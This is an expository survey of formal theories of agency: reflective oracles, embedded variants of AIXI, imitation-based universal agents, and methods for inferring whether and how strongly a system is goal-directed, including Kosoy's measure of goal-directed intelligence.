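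The basic obstacle is a program that predicts its own output and then does the opposite, since no definite prediction can be right. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this by randomising. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as whether a program outputs 1 with probability above one half, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. If the program that does the opposite queries the oracle about itself, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong.

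*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable priors over the class. Players who know the game and repeat it forever converge to approximate equilibrium. When they don't know the game, the proof of convergence requires them to use Thompson sampling, which makes them explore. The construction also gives a version of Self-AIXI whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

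No computer can run these strategies exactly, but they are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that converge on the right answer, though we can't tell from the program how close its current estimate is. Nobody has shown that AIXI is limit-computable without allowing it a margin of error, so in this respect the agent that can represent others like itself is easier to approximate.

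### Where AIXI draws the line between itself and the world

AIXI has the grain-of-truth problem too. It is incomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so it cannot correctly represent a world that contains another AIXI. It can represent a computable approximation of itself, such as MC-AIXI.

A reflective oracle solves this part of the problem, but AIXI also assumes a fixed boundary between itself and its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. A robot controlled by AIXI could learn that its camera feed goes black after a hammer blow. But it has no hypothesis in which the blow changes how it chooses actions, so it would plan as if it will still choose the best action afterwards.

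The most direct remedy is to apply the universal prior to the entire sequence of actions and perceptions, as if one program had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that does this, "joint AIXI". This agent predicts each perception from the history and its latest action, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

Under this prior, an agent's own actions change its beliefs about the world. Suppose two programs have equal weight. One prints histories in which the agent goes left and is rewarded for going left, and the other prints the same for right. If the agent supposes that it goes left, only the first program fits, so a reward seems certain. A reward seems just as certain if it supposes that it goes right, because then only the second program fits. AIXI gives each action an even chance of being rewarded, because its hypotheses don't predict its actions. Self-AIXI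 predicts its actions but keeps its weights on policies independent of its weights on environments, so it learns nothing about the world from its own choices.

Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove it. They consider perhaps the simplest responsive environment, in which every action is 0 or 1 and the agent's reward is a copy of its latest action. For some infinite sequence of actions, they show, the joint prior's predictions never converge to the correct reward, and the probability it gives to the whole record of rewards falls towards zero. AIXI's mixture can't fail in this way, because the argument behind Solomonoff's bound shows that its total error is bounded whatever the actions are.

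In this failure, the actions come from an imagined adversary who picks them to mislead the predictor, and no program can generate them. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice. The failure also depends on the prior's probabilities for the next digit adding up to less than one, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. If one rescales the probabilities to add up to one, the predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open question.

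### Agents that their environment computes

Joint AIXI can predict its own actions, but its computation still takes place outside the world. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove this separation in stages. They begin with an agent whose memory and computing steps per cycle are limited. They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's memory and code. In the final version the environment also runs the code, so the agent can die and has only the computing power its world provides.

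All that remains for anyone to choose is the agent's starting program. Let p₁ be that program, with a length of at most *l* bits, and let pₜ be what the environment has turned it into by time *t*. The best agent is the p₁ with the highest value V(p₁), where

V(p₁ … pₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(pₜ | p₁ … pₜ₋₁) [ γₜ u(p₁ … pₜ) + V(p₁ … pₜ) ]

The sum runs over all possible pₜ, ρ gives the probabilities of what the environment does next, u is a utility function, and γₜ is the weight given to time *t*.

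Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If *l* is 100, the agent might start as a ten-by-ten square of cells, which has about 10³⁰ possible patterns. Its utility might be 1 for every step in which a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving shapes called gliders arrive from outside and can destroy the heart. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect gliders and avoid them. The utility function need not appear anywhere inside the pattern. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, or mix with its surroundings until it has no clear boundary.

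The definition avoids the paradoxes of self-reference without specifying what an agent believes about itself, because the formula assigns each starting program a value based on what happens to that program. If the best program contains a model of itself, it does so because having one works well in that world.

But we can learn very little from the formula about what such a program would be like. Applying it requires either an accurate ρ, which is in effect a description of the universe, or a prior over universes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. As with computable agents in Hutter's model, every agent does badly in some environment.

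The framework lets one ask which worlds are most likely to have produced a given set of bits that implements an intelligent agent. The ordinary interaction loop cannot express this question, because in Hutter's model the agent exists from the first step. Orseau and Ring pose the question but do not answer it. The value formula cannot answer it either, since it ranks starting programs by how well they do, not by how often a world produces them.

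### When similar agents meet

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* returns to a joint prior over actions and perceptions, and treats the link between an agent's actions and its beliefs as an advantage. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent and everything around it, so the agent's own actions can be evidence about other agents.

This matters most in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays against a copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent that considers the other's choice independent of its own will defect. If the other cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns 1 + 4*q*, which is always more.

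An agent with a joint prior may instead believe that the two choices will match with probability *m*, whatever it chooses. Cooperating then earns 3m on average, and defecting earns 5(1 − m) + m, or 5 − 4m. Cooperation is better if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%, so the copies need not be perfect. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcome the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, and it recommends defecting because neither player can influence the other.

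The universal prior already leads an agent to give some weight to other agents being similar to it. If two unrelated agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, a universe that contains both needs about 2,000 bits for them. If the agents are identical, the description can include the program once and add a short instruction, perhaps 20 bits, to run it twice. The prior therefore gives the universe with identical agents about 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under such a prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The amount may be small, and the number of bits saved by sharing a description depends on the reference machine. In the example, the agent cooperates only if the link between its policy and its environment is strong enough to raise *m* above 71%.

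The argument about twins requires only a joint prior, but the general results also assume that each agent's hypotheses include the true universe. Under that assumption, an agent's predictions converge to the truth, and a group of such agents approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. For example, two agents that always cooperate never see what would have happened if one had defected. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents that start from a universal prior and whose hypotheses include one another, so no computer could run these agents exactly.

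### Imitation instead of reward

All the agents described so far maximise reward or utility. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, proposes that a universal agent could instead continue patterns it finds in its experience. Its prior, too, covers programs that generate both actions and observations. The agent acts by predicting what comes next in a pattern and supplying it.

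For example, the agent might see a list of arithmetic questions and answers with the last answer missing. A random process decides which answers the world reveals and which ones the agent has to give. The argument depends on the agent not knowing in advance which will be which. If the agent could tell the two kinds of question apart, a program could fit every revealed answer and still give wrong ones whenever it was the agent's turn.

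The agent updates its beliefs only on its observations, not on its own actions. Otherwise each mistake would count in favour of the programs that predicted it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the opposite rule, but the two rules suit different cases. In Ortega's example, the programs agree about how the world responds and differ only about what the agent does, so the agent's actions can't reveal anything about the world. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's choice is evidence about the world, because a copy elsewhere is making the same choice.

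Ortega proves a bound much like Solomonoff's. Suppose that the shortest program for the world, including the answers the world would have given, has *K* bits, and that the odds of the agent having to answer rather than watch never exceed *r* to 1. The total expected divergence between the agent's answers and the world's is then at most *rK* ln 2. If the right answers are deterministic, this also limits the expected number of mistakes. With *K* = 100 and even odds, the agent makes at most about 69 mistakes on average over an infinite run. If it has to answer nine times out of ten, the limit rises to about 624, because the agent sees fewer examples for each answer it gives.

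The bound requires a computable world that keeps providing demonstrations, and it measures only how closely the agent follows them. An agent could learn to maximise reward if it saw enough demonstrations of reward maximisation. If the demonstrations come from a poor chess player, the agent satisfies the bound by learning to play equally badly.

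## Deciding from behaviour whether a system is an agent

A program that imitates a poor chess player can make the same moves as one that tries to win but plans badly. Someone who sees only the moves has to decide which explanation to use. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, one works from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

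Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. A desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, so Newton's laws predict its path more easily. For a thermostat, the two stances are about equally simple: "start heating if it is too cold" is no shorter than "keep the room near the right temperature". For the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the intentional stance is far simpler, because the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state, while the network's mechanism is a huge list of numbers. The intentional stance is simpler even if the network only reacts to each position without searching ahead.

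### Devices and agents as rival hypotheses

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device is simply a program for a policy. An agent is a utility function together with a procedure that finds good actions for it. The observer forms one mixture of each kind:

M_d = Σ_d w(d) × probability that device *d* produces the observed actions

M_g = Σ_u w(u) × probability that an agent with utility function *u* produces them

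The weights w(d) and w(u) can come from a universal prior. The agents can make mistakes. Each takes one of its best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and the observer averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If devices and agents start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. Their devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic devices.

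When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device mixture gave its path a probability of about one in 77 million, and the agent mixture gave it about one in 82,000. The agent explanation is therefore about 940 times as likely, and P(agent) is 0.999. The other paths gave these results:

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
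| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Running in circles | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Running in circles takes as many moves away from any balloon as towards it, so none of the four goals explains it. The result for random moves means little, because assigning each move a probability of one quarter would have predicted them better than either mixture did.

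On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When agents had to keep one goal throughout, the device explanation was about a trillion times as likely as the agent explanation. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent explanation became about 700 trillion times as likely. The result can depend heavily on which agents the observer has thought of.

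The result also depends on how quickly each mixture learns a simple habit. Suppose a block of ice slides 20 cells down a corridor that leads only to the magenta balloon. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/21 = 1/84, where 1/4 is the weight of the magenta goal and 1/21 comes from averaging over ε. The device mixture initially treats the four moves as equally likely and gives the path a probability of 6/(21 × 22 × 23), or 1/1,771. These figures imply a probability of about 95% that the ice is an agent. A universal prior over devices would reduce this error, because "keep going" is a very short program.

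### What it costs to rewrite one as the other

Any agent with a computable planner can be rewritten as a device whose program contains both the planner and the goal. Its length is then at most

length of the goal + *c*

where *c* is the length of the planner, including any model of the environment that it needs. As Orseau and colleagues note, the invariance theorem guarantees such a bound. M_d is therefore at least 2^(−c) times M_g, and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches.

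Conversely, any deterministic device can be described as an agent whose only goal is to do what the device's program does. Specifying this goal takes the program itself plus a short instruction to reward obedience to it. That instruction might take 30 bits, in which case the odds that a system is a device rather than an agent cannot exceed 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to 1, ignoring the allowance for errors.

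The comparison is still informative because the two descriptions can differ greatly in length. Suppose a planner takes 3,000 bits to describe and the brick-stacking machine's goal takes 200. If no simpler mechanism produces the same behaviour, the machine takes about 3,200 bits to describe as a device and 200 as an agent. The thermostat might take 40 bits as a device and 70 as an agent with the contrived goal of obeying its own program, so the contrived goal doesn't shorten the description. Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence also handles contrived goals by taking their length into account.

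The machine has an advantage as an agent only because the agent mixture does not count the planner's length. If the observer added the planner's 3,000 bits to every agent's description, no agent would have a much shorter description than the device that contains it. Leaving out the planner's length is reasonable for an observer who already has a planner and uses it to explain many systems, but another observer may have a different planner or none.

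Orseau and colleagues consider replacing the universal prior with the speed prior, a computable alternative that also penalises slow programs. The speed prior would penalise a device that contains a planner for the planner's running time, but agents would still plan without penalty, so everything might look like an agent. The researchers suggest squaring the weight of each goal as one possible correction, so that a goal of 100 bits gets a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

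### Every system fits some goal

If the possible goals are not limited, every system counts as an agent in some sense. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a version of this. It interprets a system by imagining an environment that the system believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy has a higher chance than the system's own of succeeding at least once. If success happens whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, so every system has at least this trivial interpretation.

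A trivial goal scores poorly in Orseau and colleagues' calculation because it doesn't help predict the system's actions. If all four moves are always equally good, any particular sequence of 20 moves has a probability of only 4⁻²⁰, about one in a trillion. A more useful interpretation would make the system's policy the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists if and only if the system is deterministic. For a deterministic system, the imagined environment could pick a random moment and grant success only if every action up to then matched the system's policy. No such interpretation exists for a system that randomises, because its chance of success is an average over deterministic policies, at least one of which must do at least as well.

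Limited memory can change this. For example, a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home but cannot remember whether the first has gone by. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, but tossing a coin at each exit gets the driver home a quarter of the time, so the only optimal policy without memory is to choose at random.

In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the beliefs one attributes to a system also depend on its goal. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should act as if it has not yet succeeded, because once it has, its actions no longer matter to that goal. Its attributed beliefs therefore update as if it had learned that it hasn't succeeded, even if it has. More generally, changing the attributed beliefs can often compensate for a change in the attributed values.

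The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether optimality for some task can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. This is a fair criticism of a test that allows every goal, but Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and the resulting probability subjective. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead proposes looking inside the system to check whether its internal states change as beliefs about a partly hidden world should, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal.

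### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Even if we know that a person has goals, their behaviour may not reveal what those goals are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner represents all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

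Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, since a planner can output π whatever the reward. More data would not remove the difficulty, because they already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every evening and turns it off every morning. Friends would say that this person wants to get up early but lacks willpower. Three degenerate splits explain the behaviour equally well:

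| Split | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows the person's policy whatever the reward |

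These seem to be exactly the sort of contrived explanations that Occam's razor should eliminate. But they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy. The policy's complexity is therefore at most a few bits more than that of any pair that fits it.
2. A short program can turn the policy into each of the degenerate pairs, so these take only a few bits more than the policy.
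3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most *c* bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, where *c* is the total cost of these conversions.

The cost *c* depends on the reference machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions are short.

The proof alone doesn't show that a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs. If *c* is 50 bits, the friends' explanation could be 50 bits shorter than a degenerate pair and have 2⁵⁰ times its weight. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are much longer, which would mean the prior does favour the degenerate pairs, but they state this only as a conjecture.

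Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy already includes this effect, but a sensible split must also specify how much each person would have paid without the bias. People disagree about such judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling problem and sometimes changed their minds. If such judgements add 1,000 bits to the policy and the degenerate pairs add only 50, the prior gives a degenerate pair 2⁹⁵⁰ times as much weight as the sensible one.

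Simplicity also has trouble ruling out a planner and reward function that give the person exactly the wrong goal. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in the friends' explanation, and reverse the planner so that it treats every reward as its opposite, the new pair predicts the same behaviour. In this explanation, the person wants to get up late and fails by setting alarms. Reversing both parts takes only a few bits. A ten-bit difference would still change the odds by a factor of about a thousand, but the reference machine determines which explanation benefits.

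Every reward function fits a person's behaviour when paired with some planner, so observation cannot rule any of them out. This matters to anyone who wants to build a machine that helps the person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever such a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which the paper calls normative assumptions. One common assumption is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This would fail for the person with the alarm, because it would count repeated lapses as evidence of a wish to stay in bed. Orseau and colleagues make a similar assumption when they give all their agents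 the same imperfect planner.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test based on experiments. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method might count the rock as an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. The sliding ice is a similar case. They add that the method can't work for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because one bit already describes its behaviour and no goal could make the description shorter.

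Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the two chances swap. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was and the floor makes the mouse slip three quarters of the time. A mouse that wants cheese should switch sides in both cases, once it has had enough trials to learn about the change.

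Further experiments separate the goal from the means. The experimenters can make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. They can also prevent the mouse's choices from affecting anything that follows. If it then stops responding to changes in the cheese as well, it was adapting because of what its choices would achieve.

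Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. The most demanding assumptions are that the experimenters can impose any deterministic relation between the variables, and that agents always respond optimally to the changes. Another assumption fails when a human and a robot share a goal, and the procedure then treats them as one agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenters record. For example, if they record a mouse's position but leave out the cheese, the position will appear to be the goal.

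Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to this test. A mouse that avoids cheese as effectively as possible would also switch sides in these experiments, so the procedure would show that the mouse's choices depend on the cheese, but would not show whether it wants the cheese or wants to avoid it. Assuming that agents maximise their utility settles the question, but that assumption is normative.

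The two methods can also disagree about familiar machines. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by the causal definition, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn from rewards and then stop learning. The training process adapts to the effects of the program's actions, but the finished policy generally doesn't. By this reasoning, AlphaGo's network is not an agent by itself, although its moves are by far easiest to predict from the goal of winning. AIXI is an agent by the causal definition, because it keeps learning what its actions do.

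### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

A system can also pursue a goal to a greater or lesser degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They model a partly competent agent as one that takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is how strongly utility affects its choices. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is

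max over β of the average of [ ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n) ]

Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. With the best β, the predicted rate is also 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

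A mouse that never goes to the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, though they mention that one could give such systems negative scores. When the goal is unknown, they take the highest score over a set of utility functions. The choice of set is crucial because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. They therefore recommend goals about something other than the system's actions. Goals about a language model's own output text, for example, would be uninformative.

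One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind pushes it about. As the policy became more random, its score fell towards zero. Extending the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier. The best policy's score for this goal fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the test searched over many possible goals instead. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal with only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for.

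A low score can also mean that an agent lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate lack of ability from lack of goal-directedness by comparing how well a model does on a task with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means that it fully used them, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In one task, the model has to measure blocks and build a tower. A model that measures badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does the best it can. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had underestimated its abilities. The method requires a separate test of each relevant ability. It measures how fully a model pursues a task it is given, not which goals it has of its own.

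*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals in a model's internal states. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. Measuring goal-directedness requires choosing a set of goals, a planner and a list of variables, and different choices can reverse the result, which supports the paper's conclusion. But observers who agree on these choices can calculate the same score from the same behaviour. They can also check whether a thermostat responds to a reversed heater without agreeing on whether to call the thermostat an agent.

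## Measuring intelligence without fixing the goal

Legg and Hutter's equation measures only how much reward an agent collects, so the brick-stacking machine and a system that deliberately gives wrong answers in a quiz can both score low, however capable they are. Legg and Hutter nevertheless believed that it captured machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense". In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that treating reward as the goal is very restrictive. She wants a theory that also covers agents nobody designed to collect reward, such as those that evolve or form by accident inside another system.

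Every policy is optimal for some goal and some beliefs about the world, so being optimal in this sense cannot be the test of intelligence. The goal can be trivial, or the agent can believe that any other behaviour leads to disaster. For example, a robot that pushes against the same wall forever is acting optimally if it believes that turning round would end the world.

Kosoy considered requiring the goal and beliefs to have short descriptions. However, the same goal and beliefs might fit within a fixed limit, such as 500 bits, on one reference machine and exceed it on another. She therefore compares the length of their description with the length of the policy they explain.

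### Kosoy's definition

A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and beliefs *z* such that every policy π′ that does as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g

A policy does as well if its expected utility, calculated with *U* and *z*, is at least as high. The beliefs *z* are a weighting of environments, like AIXI's prior, and *D* measures in bits how far they depart from the universal prior. *D* is at most 1 if *z* gives every hypothesis at least half its universal weight, but it can reach 50 if some hypotheses get only 2⁻⁵⁰ of theirs.

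Suppose the shortest policy that does as well takes 1,000 bits, the goal takes 100, and *D* is 50. Then *g* is at least 1,000 − 100 − 50 = 850. It could be higher, because a different goal might explain the same policy better.

If the policy's own shortest program also has 1,000 bits, other goals might give these results:

| Goal attributed to the policy | K(U) | D | Shortest policy that does as well | Difference |
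|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal in the example | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Do exactly what the policy does | 1,030 | 0 | 1,000 | −30 |
| Nothing matters | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The opposite of the first goal | 105 | 50 | 10 | −145 |

In the second row, the goal contains a copy of the policy, so it is slightly longer than the policy. In the third row, every policy does equally well, including very short ones. The last row assumes that doing nothing would serve the opposite goal better than the policy does. Armstrong and Mindermann used explanations like these to show that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's goals. These explanations add nothing to a policy's score on Kosoy's measure, but only because the measure assumes that an intelligent agent does well at what it wants.

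One commenter objected that any policy can be turned into a goal by rewarding whatever the policy does, so a policy can never be much longer than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true only of goals constructed this way, and that other goals may be far shorter than the policy.

### Hiding a policy in the beliefs

Kosoy expected *D* to prevent people from hiding the policy in the beliefs instead of the goal, but the formula still allows it. For example, a dogmatic prior can assign a weight of 0.9 to an environment that gives full reward only while the agent follows a list of a million actions chosen by coin tosses. Every hypothesis keeps at least a tenth of its universal weight, so *D* is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Under these beliefs, only policies that follow the whole list do as well as the list, and they take about a million bits to describe. If the goal of collecting reward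 takes 100 bits, the pointless list has a *g* of nearly a million.

The tentative definition in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* avoids this. It restricts the beliefs to universal priors and counts the length of the machine *M* that each prior is based on:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is taken over every policy π′ that does at least as well as π at the goal *U* under machine *M*'s prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the goal and the machine. A machine with the random list built in takes about a million bits to describe, so the list no longer provides any advantage.

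This version also shows why the choice of reference machine has a limited effect on the score. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes each of the two lengths in the formula by at most *c*, the length of an interpreter, so their difference changes by at most 2*c*. With interpreters of 1,000 bits, a score of 850 could still become anything up to 2,850. But the limit is the same for every policy, however complex. Kosoy points out that the Legg-Hutter measure has no useful limit of this kind.

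The machine that defines AIXI's prior still matters because it determines what AIXI does. On some machines, AIXI goes left for ever because it expects low reward if it does anything else. It then behaves exactly like a program of ten or twenty bits, so its *g* can't exceed twenty or so. But the Legg-Hutter measure based on the same machine would give this behaviour the highest possible score.

### Perfect goal-directedness

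Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if *g* is infinite, meaning that no computable policy matches it at its own goal. AIXI is perfectly goal-directed on machines where no computable policy can do as well as it does.

No computable policy can be perfectly goal-directed. Every policy does as well as itself, so a policy with a 1,000-bit program can't have a *g* above roughly 1,000. Kosoy suggests reading *g* as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Computable policies can have a *g* as high as one likes, and in some of them nearly all the bits contribute.

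A perfectly goal-directed policy must also be optimal. If some policy did better, a computable policy could imitate it closely and long enough to do better too, and *g* would be finite. Changing the reference machine can't affect which policies have an infinite *g*, since it shifts each score by at most a finite amount.

Mixtures fill every gap between possible values of the Legg-Hutter measure, but Kosoy lists the size of the gaps between possible values of *g* as an open problem.

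### Short programs that compute for a long time

Kosoy first thought that *g* would be useless unless it accounted for computing time, because the phrase "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is hardly longer than the goal and beliefs themselves. She then realised that the phrase is not a program. Under a universal prior, there is in general no program that finds the best policy.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that computable planners still cause a problem. Suppose a general planner makes better plans the longer it computes, up to a time limit. A program can specify an extremely long limit in a few bits by using a very fast-growing function.

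Suppose that the planner takes 3,000 bits to describe, the brick-stacking machine's goal takes 200 and the time limit takes 40. Someone could give the same planner any goal that an observer attributes to the machine, and the new machine would probably do at least as well at that goal. Describing the new machine takes only 3,040 bits more than describing its goal, so the old machine's *g* can't be much above 3,040. A version that planned for a billion years before placing each brick might score only a few bits more than one that planned for a second. The commenter offers this as a heuristic argument, because a planner aimed at the wrong goal might do better for some goals.

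Kosoy agreed that this is an important point and said she expected the version without computing costs to be only a toy model. In her earlier proposal, she had described a version that replaces K with a total cost, C. It adds up five costs, each multiplied by a price:

- the length of the program
- the time and the memory that the policy needs to choose its actions
- the time and the memory needed to prepare the policy beforehand, which for a learning system means its training.

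Time is counted by its logarithm, so that searching for information adds about as much to the total as storing it. For example, storing a lock's 40-bit combination adds 40 bits to a program, and trying all the combinations takes 2⁴⁰ steps, whose base-2 logarithm is also 40.

If the brick-stacking machine needs 2⁶⁰ steps to choose an action, this adds 60 to its complexity when time has a weight of 1, and 3,000 when it has a weight of 50. The goal's own complexity stays low if counting stacked bricks is easy. The machine then scores much higher, provided that no less complex policy stacks as many bricks. A goal that just encodes the policy doesn't raise the score, because checking whether the machine did what the policy does takes about as much computation as running the policy. This version therefore gives high scores when a goal is easy to evaluate but hard to achieve.

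The choice of prices can also affect the score. Kosoy claims that raising them can lower *g* by at most a constant, so an agent that is very intelligent at low prices remains so at high ones. She also thinks that a policy that is perfectly goal-directed at low prices remains so at higher ones, in which case the lowest price at which it is perfectly goal-directed could serve as another measure of intelligence.

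A policy's memory also limits its *g*. Suppose a policy has 1,000 internal states, three possible observations and two actions. A table can describe it with 3,000 entries, each using about 10 bits for the next state and 1 for the action, so *g* can't be much above 33,000. Nobody knows whether any policies come close to such limits. A commenter tried to prove a far lower limit with a short program that tests every policy of a given size and copies the best one. Kosoy answered that no program can calculate how well a policy does under a universal prior. A program could estimate this more closely if it included some digits of an uncomputable number, but the digits would make it longer.

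### How rare intelligence is

Kosoy's original proposal also covers how common intelligent policies are. She thought one could prove that if a computable procedure draws policies at random, then for any positive probability, such as one in a million, some level of *g* is so high that the procedure has less than that probability of reaching it.

This implies very little about intelligence below that level. As *g* increases, the probability of reaching it always falls towards the probability of an infinite score, so the claim holds for any procedure that never produces a perfectly goal-directed policy. Even if a factory always builds the same brick-stacking machine, so that all its machines are equally capable, the claim holds because none of them scores above about 3,040.

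A more informative conjecture in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that when a program uses random bits to draw policies, their average *g* is at most about the length of the program. Ignoring the unknown constant, the average for a 500-bit program would be at most 500. Since negative scores hardly occur, no more than about 1% of the policies could then reach 50,000.

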